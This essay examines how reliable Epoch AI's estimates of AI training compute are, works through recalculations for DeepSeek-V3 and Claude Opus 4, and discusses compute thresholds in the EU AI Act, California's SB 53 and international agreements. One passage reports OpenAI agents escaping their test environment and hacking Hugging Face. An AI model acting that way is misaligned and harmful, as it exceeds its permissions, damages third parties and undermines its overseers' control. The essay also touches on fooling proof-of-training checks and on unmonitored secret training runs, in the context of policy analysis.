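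Some of Epoch AI's predictions still can't be tested. In 2025, it predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models and published a loss of 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, far below GPT-4.5's, but it hasn't published a FLOP figure for either model. The lower loss could come from more compute, better algorithms or better data.

### Disclosures are unchecked too

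Epoch prefers a developer's reported total for training compute to its own estimate, which is usually sensible because the developer has the logs. But a published total can be wrong if the developer calculated it from a poor assumption, as happened with the Transformer. It can also be correct but cover something different from Epoch's total.

Anthropic's statement illustrates the second problem. The company has clarified that its figures include reinforcement learning, as Epoch's do. But according to 机器之心, the ceiling of 10^26 FLOP applies to a single training run, and Nesov suspects that both Anthropic and OpenAI keep pretraining the same model over several releases. Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, releases it, then trains it with another 4 × 10^25 and releases it again under a new name. Each run is below 10^26, but Epoch would count 1.2 × 10^26 for the second release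 because it includes the training of any earlier model it was built on.

It's also unclear whether Anthropic counted the compute for generating synthetic data, or which number format it used, so the ceiling is a poor guide to how much hardware the training took.

Anthropic has some interest in low totals, which make its researchers look efficient and support its case that regulators shouldn't rely on 10^26 FLOP alone. That isn't a reason to think the statement is false. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, and a false claim about training compute would be risky for a company that has to report to regulators. But nobody outside the company appears to have checked the figures. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators from several organizations about as much access to its systems and data as its internal risk assessment teams have, so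 they could compare a claim about training compute with the company's records.

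## Checking an entry from outside

Few users of Epoch AI's database will see a developer's records, but they can check a lot without them. An outsider can redo nearly the whole estimate for a model with public weights and a detailed paper, though there is no calculation to redo for some closed models.

### What Epoch publishes

Epoch AI offers the database as a CSV file, a plain table that any spreadsheet program can open, and updates it daily. Anyone may reuse the data if they credit Epoch. By Epoch AI's own count, someone checking a compute figure has these things to work with:

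- links to sources, on 3,690 of the 3,731 entries (99%)
- notes with evidence and arithmetic, on 1,690 entries (45%)
- a field for the estimation method, on 1,449 entries (39%)
- a public notebook, with code that anyone can run, for estimates based on benchmark scores
- an email address for reporting mistakes

The 45% is better than it sounds, because only 1,429 entries have a compute figure to explain. At least 261 of the notes must belong to entries without one. The totals don't show how many of the 1,429 figures lack a note, but anyone with the file can count them. At least 20 entries list an estimation method but have no compute figure. Malik's counts imply there were at least 59 in March 2026, so Epoch may be fixing them.

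Outside readers can use a link to check an entry only while the linked page exists. Malik found archived copies of sources for 22 of 3,237 entries. The lack of archived copies matters most for closed models, whose sources are often announcements and news articles that can change or disappear.

It is also hard to tell whether Epoch has revised an estimate, because an entry's "last modified" date doesn't show what changed. An outsider needs an older copy of the file to compare, such as the one DataHub published in March 2026. DataHub lists about 21,600 rows, nearly seven times as many as Malik found that month. This is probably because many notes contain line breaks (Malik cleaned 5,538 such cells), so a program that counts lines counts one model several times.

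### Four checks

A compute figure can be wrong for several reasons, and each calls for its own check:

- **Arithmetic:** do the numbers in the notes produce the recorded figure?
- **Sourcing:** does the linked source contain what the notes attribute to it?
- **Assumptions:** are the values that Epoch had to fill in reasonable?
- **Truth:** is the source itself right?

| Check | Open weights and a detailed paper | Closed, but documented | Closed and undocumented |
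|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | yes | yes | only if the notes contain a calculation |
| Sourcing | yes | yes | partly, if the leak or remark is still online |
| Assumptions | yes, and there are few | yes, mainly utilization | only by comparison with other models |
| Truth | for the parameters, but not the data or chip-time | no | no |

GPT-3 is a closed but documented model. OpenAI published its training FLOP, token count and parameter count, so a reader can recalculate the FLOP from the other two figures. But nobody outside the company can inspect the model to confirm how many parameters it has.

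Even checking the arithmetic can take some guesswork. The recorded figure for Llama 2 70B seems to be the average of the two calculations in its notes, but the notes don't mention averaging.

An outsider could choose which entries to read first by using a script to multiply 6 by the parameters, dataset size and number of epochs in every row, then looking for large differences from the recorded compute. Many of the differences would be false alarms. The columns that DataHub lists include total parameters but no separate count of active ones, so mixture-of-experts models would stand out even if their figures were right. Some older entries may also give the size of a text dataset in words instead of tokens, as was the rule in Epoch AI's 2024 guide.

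### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released with public weights in December 2024, is one of the best-documented large models and a good one to recalculate. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens. The 6ND rule then gives:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This covers only pretraining. DeepSeek used 2,664,000 H800 GPU-hours for pretraining, 119,000 for extending the model to longer texts, and 5,000 for post-training. If utilization was similar throughout, the two later stages added about 5%, for a total of 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP. An entry that follows Epoch's rules should be close to that.

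DeepSeek has also published a more detailed count. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) puts training compute at 250 billion operations per token for sequences of 4,096 tokens. Over 14.8 trillion tokens, that comes to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, or 13% more than 6ND. Attention probably explains most of the difference. DeepSeek also trained the model to predict more than one token ahead, using extra layers that aren't needed to run the finished model. One such layer would add a few percent to the training compute.

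However, for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the detailed count by Zhao and colleagues gives 394 billion operations per token, less than the 432 billion from 6N. Counting attention should make the number larger. They may have left out embeddings, but that would explain only part of the gap. The 250 billion figure is therefore a useful rough check on 6ND, but it isn't clearly more accurate.

The chip-hours allow another comparison. Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100* lists a sparse BF16 peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second, so the dense peak is half that. If the H800 has the same peak, the BF16 utilization was:

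3.3 × 10^24 ÷ (2,664,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s) ≈ 35%

The same speed is about 17% of the FP8 peak. DeepSeek ran most of the large matrix multiplications in FP8 but kept attention and some other parts in higher precision, so utilization measured against a combined peak would fall between the two percentages.

A comment under *artemium's shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, multiplies 2.8 million H800-hours by an FP8 peak of 1.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s and an assumed utilization of 40% to get about 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP. That peak is well below the H100's FP8 peak of 1.98 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Epoch AI has also used an FP8 peak for the H800 that is only 1.5 times its BF16 peak. Both choices may come from mixing two versions of the H100, because the FP8 peak of the slower PCIe version is about 1.5 times the BF16 peak of the faster SXM version.

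| Calculation | FLOP | Ratio to 6ND |
|---|---|---|
| 6ND | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek's operations per token | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1.1 |
| Pretraining hours at the BF16 peak, 40% utilization | 3.8 × 10^24 | 1.2 |
| The LessWrong comment | 5.6 × 10^24 | 1.7 |
| Pretraining hours at the full FP8 peak, 40% utilization | 7.6 × 10^24 | 2.3 |

All five results are within a factor of 3 of the 6ND figure, so a Confident label would be reasonable. The two highest are the least reliable because they were calculated by applying a utilization rate typical of BF16 to FP8 peak throughput.

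These checks test whether DeepSeek's numbers are consistent with each other. Anyone can also check one input against the released weights by adding up the parameters and working out how many process each token. According to Zhao and colleagues, the complete model runs on a server with a consumer GPU costing about $10,000, so an outsider could also use a profiler to count the operations in a forward pass.

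Nobody can tell from the weights how many tokens DeepSeek used or how long its chips ran. The reported numbers are plausible, since 2,048 chips would need 54 days to provide the pretraining hours. But the match between the hours and the tokens is weaker evidence than it seems, because DeepSeek may have calculated the total hours from a rate instead of adding up its logs. It gives a rate of 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, and multiplying that by 14.8 trillion tokens gives exactly the reported 2,664,000 chip-hours.

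The use of FP8 weakens the comparison further. If DeepSeek had trained on twice as many tokens in the same number of hours, utilization would have been 69% of the BF16 peak, which would be hard to believe for training in BF16, but only 35% of the FP8 peak, which is unremarkable. So the chip-hours are also consistent with a training run twice as large as the one DeepSeek described. There is no particular reason to suspect one, although DeepSeek has some interest in a low figure because it presents the low cost of training as one of the model's main achievements.

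### Claude Opus 4

For Claude Opus 4, most of these calculations are impossible. Epoch AI lists 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP and rates the figure as speculative.

The arithmetic check fails because the notes contain a range, 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, but no calculation that leads to the recorded figure. Epoch has used the geometric mean of a range for other models, which here would give 1.0 × 10^26. The ordinary average is 1.25 × 10^26. The recorded figure is exactly three times Epoch's estimate for Claude Sonnet 4. Epoch may have assumed that the larger model used three times as much compute, but the notes don't include this assumption.

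Epoch has no external source for Opus 4's compute. It inferred the figure from its estimates for other models, mainly Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose compute it considers similar to GPT-4's. Readers can check the Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimate by rerunning Epoch's benchmark notebook with different benchmarks or reference models, or by looking up the remark Anthropic's chief executive made about the model's cost. The GPT-4 figure comes from second-hand reporting.

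Epoch's main assumption, that Opus 4 took more compute than Claude 3.5 Sonnet because it is larger, is a reasonable guess but open to argument. A larger model needs more compute only if the developer doesn't cut the number of training tokens by the same factor. Epoch adds that Opus 4 could be comparable in scale to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. This barely narrows the estimate, because Epoch's figures for those two models, 6.4 × 10^25 and 4.6 × 10^26, differ by a factor of seven. Grok 3's figure is also more than twice the top of the range for Opus 4.

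An outsider can't check Epoch's entry for Opus 4 any further, because Anthropic hasn't published the model's parameter count, training tokens, chips or training time. Someone could object to Epoch's reasoning and offer a different number, but neither side could show that its number was right.

### Inconsistencies in the documentation

Some errors are visible without recalculating anything. Epoch AI's main data page still defines frontier models as the top ten by training compute, while its guide to the fields says the top five, even though its *Changelog* records a clarification from May 2025. To find out which definition Epoch applies, a reader can sort the models by date, rank them by compute and compare the result with the 138 that Epoch marks as frontier. The difference matters for trends because the training compute of the sixth to tenth largest models may not grow at the same rate as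 that of the top five.

The threshold for a "highly cited" model is likewise 1,000 or 5,000 citations, depending on the page, so a paper with 3,000 would make its model notable only under the lower threshold. This could particularly affect academic models, which are less likely to qualify through training cost or number of users.

Other mistakes are easier to recognise. Epoch AI's inclusion page has a blank where the number of models with compute estimates should be. The guide to the fields shows a piece of website code instead of the list of domains, and it lists Llama 2 70B's training compute as "8.1e+0", or about eight operations, evidently because most of the exponent is missing.

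Malik found problems in the data files as well. The guide requires every model name to be unique, but Malik had to remove 15 duplicates. Another 83 models appeared in the files for notable or large-scale models but not in the main file, which should contain them all. Some of these may be the same models under slightly different names.

Malik's summary statistics also include values worth checking. The highest hardware utilization is 93%, far above what developers normally report, and the smallest training dataset has a size of zero. The problems suggest that Epoch could manage its files more carefully. But Malik was cleaning the data for a university course and didn't recalculate any compute figures, so they are weak evidence about the accuracy of the estimates.

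### How Epoch checks its own data

Epoch AI's current documentation contains little about quality control. *Data on AI Models* (2025) mentions a process for "auditing accuracy", but the page on database updates covers only new models, citation counts and the daily file.

Epoch AI's older guide, last edited in February 2024, has the fullest description of how models were submitted and documented. Epoch's staff, contractors and outside volunteers could submit models. Contributors had to record their calculations in the notes and state where they had found each value, such as a particular figure on page 9 of a paper. If a calculation had more than about five terms or went beyond simple arithmetic, they had to link to a notebook. When contributors follow these rules, an outsider can quickly check the arithmetic and sources.

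The database manager reviewed outside submissions before adding them. Epoch expected reviewers to look for obviously wrong values, check the more confident entries more precisely, and sample new contributors' work thoroughly, but not to repeat all the work. The manager also arranged periodic spot checks of existing entries. This process should catch gross errors but could easily miss an error of a factor of 2. Epoch doesn't appear to have published the results of any spot check, so outsiders can't tell how many errors the checks found.

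Epoch has published an error rate for one field, the number format. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) describes how Epoch fills in this field. A program searches each model's technical report and public code for terms such as "fp16" and saves the 3,000 characters on either side. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then extracts evidence and, in a second step, weighs it and chooses a label. The program found a format for 272 of 837 notable models.

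Epoch AI's staff labelled 194 models by hand and found that the program was wrong on eight, or 4%. Its documentation gives the same rate for 192 models. With a sample of that size, the true rate could be from about 2% to 8%. Most of the errors involved indirect clues, such as the hardware available at the time. Sometimes the sources conflicted, and sometimes the language model drew a firm conclusion from weak evidence. The code is public, so outsiders can repeat the test.

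A 4% error rate is low enough for studying how number formats spread. These errors have a limited effect on training compute estimates, because estimates based on counting operations don't use the format. In a hardware-based estimate, however, confusing BF16 with FP8 on an H100 would change the result by a factor of 2. The 4% rate also doesn't measure mistakes in parameter counts, tokens or chip-hours, and Epoch seems to have published no comparable test for those.

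Epoch has reported much larger errors in FrontierMath, its test of advanced mathematics. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* gives an error rate of 43% for most of the first version and 40% for the hardest tier, and Epoch adjusts the scores accordingly. The compute database is probably far more accurate, because copying numbers out of papers is a very different task from writing difficult mathematics problems. Still, FrontierMath shows that careful experts can produce a dataset with many errors and not know the error rate until someone measures it.

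### Corrections and recalculations

According to the older guide, users outside Epoch report errors by emailing the data team. Staff discuss the error in comments on the entry, compare the old value with the proposed one, and change the entry if necessary. If nobody can supply a better value, the entry gets the status "Wrong" and disappears from the list of notable models.

This is a sensible procedure, but it leaves no public record. The *Changelog* has only three entries, the latest from July 2025, and all concern the documentation or how the website displays the data. There seems to be no list of corrected compute figures. An outsider therefore can't find out how often Epoch has corrected its estimates, whether the corrections tend to raise or lower them, or who spotted the errors. Comparing old and new copies of the file would show what changed but not always why, since Epoch may also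 change a figure when the developer publishes new information.

Published recalculations by outsiders are also rare, and each covers a single model, as the LessWrong comment on DeepSeek-V3 does. Recounting the operations in the original Transformer shows that Epoch's worked example is about 27% too low. People probably recalculate models that interest them or figures that look wrong, so we can't tell from these cases how common errors are.

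A random sample would be more informative and wouldn't need to be large. If a researcher recalculated 60 randomly chosen figures and found no serious errors, the rate of serious errors across the whole database would probably be below 5%. The researcher could check arithmetic, sourcing and assumptions, but would still have to trust the developers' own numbers.

### Testing the source itself

Outsiders need evidence from the training run to test a developer's numbers. Cryptographers and machine learning researchers have proposed schemes called proof-of-training or proof-of-learning. The developer regularly saves copies of the model during training and records which data it used between copies. A verifier then picks a few of these intervals at random, repeats the training from the copy at the start of each, and checks that the result matches the copy at the end.

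If the saved copies of the model form an unbroken chain from the untrained network to the released version, the records also show how many tokens the developer used. Repeating 1% of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining would be expensive for a university. It would take about 27,000 H800-hours, or 13 hours on a cluster as large as DeepSeek's.

There are several obstacles. Chips don't always add numbers in the same order, so repeating the same training run can give slightly different results, and the verifier must decide how much difference to accept. A dishonest developer can try to exploit that tolerance, and researchers have found ways to fool some versions of the scheme. The verifier also needs the training data and the saved copies, which are among a company's most valuable secrets. The proof covers only the steps that produced the final model, so it leaves out experiments and the compute that other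 models used to generate training data. Researchers have demonstrated these schemes on small models, but there seems to be no public case of a frontier developer using one.

Independent auditors with access to a company's records are a more practical option for now. An auditor could compare the reported chip-hours with the logs of the software that assigns jobs to chips, the data center's electricity use and the settings in the training code. A company would find it difficult to falsify all of these consistently. The main weakness is that an auditor might never learn about training on chips that the company rented elsewhere and left out of its records.

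Auditors in other industries review confidential records and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on, and researchers have proposed doing the same for AI companies' safety and security claims. Some AI companies have begun to give outside evaluators access to internal evidence, as Anthropic did with METR. But there is no established standard for auditing a training compute figure. Without one, two careful auditors could reach different totals for the same model if only one counted the compute used to generate synthetic data. If auditors agreed on what to count, they could confirm the total without publishing the parameter and token counts the developer wants to keep secret.

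## Using the estimates for legal thresholds and international agreements

Some laws place duties on a developer once a model's training compute exceeds a fixed threshold. These duties depend on the actual compute used, which the developer knows, not on Epoch AI's estimate. But outsiders who want to work out which models a law covers often have nothing better than Epoch's estimate.

### Thresholds and duties

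The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", as Heim and Koessler (2024) explain in *Training Compute Thresholds*. Providers' duties for such models have applied since August 2025, and under the timetable adopted in 2024 the European Commission could start fining providers a year later. The EU can raise or lower the threshold.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, this total counts both integer and floating-point operations and includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model above this threshold, and a "large" one if it and its affiliates also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

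| Law | Who has duties | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, keep the model secure, report serious incidents |
| SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP | Publish a basic transparency report, report critical safety incidents |
| SB 53 | The same developers, if their revenue exceeds $500 million | Also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a fuller report on each released model |

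An analysis by the California State Assembly describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent.

Regulators may therefore hold information that the public lacks. In the EU, a provider must tell the Commission that its model has reached the threshold. In California, developers send the state incident reports and assessments of the risks from using models internally, both of which are exempt from the public records law. California doesn't require developers to disclose a FLOP total, though, so the state may know that a company is above 10^26 FLOP without knowing by how much.

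New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes them as similar frameworks inspired by SB 53, under which companies design their own safety practices and the government checks their claims. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) set out recommendations, which are not yet law, for a stricter system with state standards for all AI companies and the power to order an emergency shutdown.

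SB 53's definitions may change too. The Department of Technology must recommend any updates by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. It must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, and whether anyone other than the developer can verify this. A compute threshold does well on the first test, since developers plan their training runs in advance, but it currently does badly on the second. Epoch has no compute figure for 62% of its models, and many of its figures for leading models are rough.

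### The chance that a model is over the threshold

Suppose Epoch lists a model at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, half of California's threshold. The recorded figure is below the line, but the true total may not be. If the error is log-normal and the recorded figure is the median, the distance to the threshold in standard deviations is:

z = log₁₀(threshold ÷ estimate) ÷ standard deviation

A factor of 2 is 0.301 orders of magnitude. Epoch's Confident label corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.29 orders of magnitude, so a factor of 2 is 1.04 standard deviations, and about 15% of a normal distribution lies beyond that point. The last two columns show how low or high a recorded figure must be for 95% certainty about which side of 10^26 the model is on.

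| Label | z | Chance that the model exceeds 10^26 | 95% sure it is below | 95% sure it is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 1.04 | 15% | under 3.3 × 10^25 | over 3 × 10^26 |
| Likely | 0.50 | 31% | under 1 × 10^25 | over 1 × 10^27 |
| Speculative | 0.33 | 37% | under 3.2 × 10^24 | over 3.1 × 10^27 |

For 95% certainty that a model is above or below a threshold, its estimate must differ from the threshold by the factor its label gives, which is 3, 10 or 31. This is because a 90% interval leaves a 5% chance on each side. Every figure in the last two columns is ten times smaller for the EU's threshold.

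No entry in the database is as high as 10^27 FLOP, so a reader who has only the figure and the label cannot be 95% certain that a given Likely or Speculative entry exceeds California's threshold. Claude Opus 4, listed at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP and rated Speculative, has a 58% chance of exceeding it.

These percentages assume that the label describes the compute figure, but it may reflect doubt about the parameters or the dataset. They also assume that Epoch and the law count the same stages of training. Where Epoch gives an explicit interval, the interval is better than the label. For GPT-4, the Speculative label implies a 64% chance of exceeding the EU's threshold, while Epoch's 90% interval implies a chance of about 90%.

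The calculation also assumes that, before considering the evidence about a particular model, its training compute is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude. Past data support this reasonably well. Kumar and Manning found that each tenfold range of model sizes received about ten times as much total compute as the range below it, so each range contained roughly the same number of models. This pattern must break down near the frontier, where companies run out of chips. If we rule out anything above 10^27 FLOP, twice the estimate for Grok 4, the chance for the Speculative entry falls from 37% to 32%.

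A simple count of entries above a threshold does not account for this. Ten Speculative entries at 5 × 10^25 would add nothing to the count of models above 10^26, although on these assumptions the true compute of about four of them would exceed that threshold.

### Forecasts of how many models will qualify

Lawmakers also need to know how many models a threshold will cover in later years, and two studies from 2025 used Epoch's data to forecast this.

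Epoch AI first projected the compute of the largest training run in each future year from hardware spending, computing speed per dollar and the length of the run. It then assumed that the compute of other models would be distributed below that maximum much as it had been since 2010. Finally, it drew as many models from that distribution as it expected developers to release, and counted those above each threshold. Readers can explore the results in an interactive tool.

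| Epoch's scenario | Models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | about 80 | 528 |

Spending on the largest cluster levels off at $30 billion in the conservative scenario and reaches about $1 trillion in the aggressive one. Epoch lowered its spending assumptions for the median and aggressive scenarios because the training runs would together have needed an unreasonable amount of electricity by 2030.

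Kumar and Manning started instead from the total compute available for AI, which they assumed would grow about 4.1-fold a year. They allocated 40% of it (30% from 2027) to training released models and divided that share among models of different sizes. They forecast that by the end of 2028 there would be 165 models above 10^25 FLOP (90% interval: 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (45 to 148).

The two forecasts are compatible. Epoch's median count roughly doubles each year between 2027 and 2030, which would put it near 120 at the end of 2028. Their agreement isn't strong confirmation, because both studies extrapolate from the same database.

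Neither forecast is a count of the models a law would cover. Epoch counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because they share a pretraining run, but a regulator might count them as two. Kumar and Manning point out that the EU's rules wouldn't apply to a model available only in China and might not apply to video generators, but could apply to companies that modify someone else's model.

We can't yet say whether the forecast of about 30 was right. Epoch's estimates above 10^26 FLOP include Grok 3, Grok 4, Claude Opus 4 and possibly GPT-4.5, but almost all the leading models of the past year have no estimate. The indirect evidence suggests 30 was too high. In Epoch's median scenario, the compute of the largest run grew 4.6-fold a year. Starting from Grok 3 in February 2025, that would give about 7.5 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026, or 15 times the largest run Epoch knows of. Anthropic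 has also said most of its 2026 models stayed below 10^26. But other companies may have trained much larger models without publishing the figures, so the conservative forecast of 10 could be too low.

Kumar and Manning also tested a threshold that moves with the frontier. If a law covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, it would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with an interval of 6 to 35. A regulator could plan for that number, but the threshold would depend on the size of a single training run, which the developer might keep secret. If Grok 4 were the largest run, a threefold error in its compute estimate would shift the threshold threefold. Developers also couldn't be sure before training whether their models would be covered, since a competitor might finish a larger one first.

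### Public estimates in an agreement between states

If several states agreed to keep every training run below 10^26 FLOP, inspectors could use public estimates to decide whom to question, to check what a company or state declares, or to prove a breach. Each use would need more accuracy than the one before.

For deciding whom to question, even rough estimates are useful. The table compares two rules that inspectors could adopt, assuming that every estimate has the accuracy of a Likely label:

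| Inspectors ask questions if the public estimate is above | Compliant model at 5 × 10^25 flagged | Model in breach at 3 × 10^26 flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 31% | 78% |
| 10^27 | 2% | 19% |

Under the first rule, 50 compliant models of that size would produce about 15 false alarms. That's tolerable if a false alarm leads to a letter and a request for records, but unacceptable if it leads to an accusation. The second rule would produce about one false alarm but miss four out of five breaches. Estimates of this quality can't prove a breach under any rule.

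Epoch's estimates are of limited use for checking the training compute that companies declare. If Epoch had listed a model at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP with a Speculative label, a declaration of 8 × 10^25 would be consistent with that estimate, but so would any declaration between about 5 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^27. A Confident estimate would allow a narrower range, but Epoch can usually be confident only because the developer published the model's parameter and token counts, or the total compute itself. Comparing a declaration with such an estimate therefore mostly checks whether the developer is consistent with its own earlier statements. This could still catch a company that changed its story, or one that had boasted about its chips before the agreement existed.

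For proof, inspectors would need the training logs or evidence that the developer doesn't control, such as a cloud provider's records. Someone estimating compute from public sources has access to neither. Heim and Koessler say one advantage of compute as a measure is that a cloud provider can confirm how much a customer used without revealing how the customer designed its model.

### Unreleased models and the incentive to say less

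The database can include only publicly known models. In 2025, Epoch thought the largest models at any given time would probably be publicly known, though smaller ones might not be. That assumption is weaker now that Anthropic has disclosed several internal models more capable than any it had released. An international agreement would also have to deal with states that train models in secret, and Epoch's staff would have no paper, benchmark score or launch event to work from. Domestic law can handle undisclosed models better, because SB 53 applies from the start of training and covers risks from internal use.

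If the estimates had legal consequences, developers would also have a reason to disclose less. xAI advertised the size of its cluster when a large training run was good publicity. If the same announcement could lead to an inspection, a company might describe its cluster less precisely or stop publishing benchmark scores, which would make the estimates less accurate.

Public estimates can also prompt companies to disclose information. Ethan Mollick heard from Anthropic about Claude 3.7 Sonnet's training compute only after he published a piece about the model, as the note quoted by Willison shows. Anthropic also made its statement about its 2026 models in response to outside estimates that it considered too high. But a company has more reason to correct an estimate that wrongly puts it above a threshold than one that wrongly puts it below. If companies correct only the first kind of error,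 the remaining figures will tend to be too low. An agreement could remove the benefit of staying silent by treating a refusal to disclose as a reason for inspection.

### Whether to lower the threshold to 10^25

Anthropic's Sam McCandlish argues that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP on its own can miss very capable models, because much of the recent progress has come from better algorithms. AI systems are starting to do some of the algorithmic research, so capabilities could improve faster even if training runs don't grow. According to IT之家, Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish also wants rules to account for what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research.

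As an example, McCandlish says the 10^26 threshold kept regulation from covering an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Pho (2026) reports the state's explanation that the incident didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold, in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. That reporting threshold could refer to the seriousness of the harm instead of the model's compute, in which case a lower compute threshold wouldn't have helped.

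The general argument doesn't depend on this case. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* makes a similar point about fixed thresholds, using an estimate that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 16 months. At that rate, it would take about four and a half years before 10^25 FLOP could achieve what took 10^26 when the law passed. At the sixfold yearly improvement that Ho and colleagues estimated, it would take 15 months. California passed SB 53 in September 2025, so on the faster estimate the threshold would already have to be ten times lower to cover the same capabilities. But that estimate's range is very wide and includes no improvement at all.

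David Sacks, formerly an AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects to the 10^25 FLOP threshold in a draft federal bill written by Anthropic. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he said the bill would eventually cover "most of Silicon Valley". EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks also compared the threshold with leading models, placing it about 100 times below a frontier of roughly 10^27 FLOP.

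The gap appears smaller in the public figures. Epoch's estimate for Grok 4 is 50 times the proposed threshold, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 are less than 10 times above it. But Sacks is right that 10^25 FLOP is within reach of much smaller companies. At 40% utilization, it takes about 7 million H100-hours, which would cost $14 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. For this reason, *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (Clark, 2024) predicted that the EU would have to regulate many more companies than it had expected. A revenue test like California's would exempt most startups, and McCandlish's recommendation applies only to large developers.

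In Kumar and Manning's forecast for the end of 2028, lowering the threshold tenfold, to 10^25 FLOP, only roughly doubles the number of models above it, from 81 to 165. The lower threshold would also make Epoch's estimates more useful for the largest models. Grok 4's estimate is so far above 10^25 that, even if it were labelled Speculative, there would be little doubt that the model exceeded the threshold. The uncertain cases would be smaller models, whose developers more often publish parameter and token counts.

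Heim and Koessler accept that better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, but they also give reasons to raise it. If models just above the line turn out to pose little risk, or if cheaper computing brings in many developers with few resources, a low threshold wastes effort. They defend compute as a first filter for choosing which models a regulator should examine, but they think tests of the models themselves should determine what precautions a developer must take. Developers can calculate compute before training, and using less of it to avoid the law usually produces a weaker model.

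Moderate errors are acceptable for that purpose. Heim and Koessler note that training compute has grown about fourfold a year, so undercounting by a factor of 2 would delay a developer's duties by about six months. Epoch AI and its co-authors from Google DeepMind also see compute as a way to choose models for scrutiny, but warn that even this use could fail if more and more capability comes from sources the count leaves out. Their example is tools such as Claude Code, which make a model much more capable without further training.

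### Efficient training and limits on compute

Efficient training is a bigger problem for an international agreement. After Anthropic's statement, backslashN wrote on LessWrong that it seemed like "really bad news" for proposals that rely on verifying compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would make algorithmic progress public, on the assumption that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit it. If dangerous models need less compute than Plan A assumes, they could be trained on smaller clusters that nobody monitors. Another user, 2001zhaozhao, replied that secret projects would be easier than Plan A assumes, so a pause in AI development couldn't last as long.

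Vladimir Nesov replied that the answer depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that newer methods use compute about three times as efficiently. If both guesses are right, training a model as capable as Fable 5.0 would still take 10^26 FLOP, and matching Fable 5.2 would take more. At 40% utilization, 10^26 FLOP would occupy about 29,000 H100s for 100 days, which would be hard to hide. After another year of sixfold improvement, about 4,900 H100s would be enough, or about 1,600 if training ran for 300 days.

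So an agreement with a monitoring limit set at today's level might work for a while, but the states would have to keep lowering the limit, and the number of sites to inspect would grow each time. The argument for compute as a first filter is weaker here than in domestic law. A regulator who looks at too many models can test them and let most go, but inspectors can't test a model trained on a cluster below the limit, because they wouldn't know it existed.
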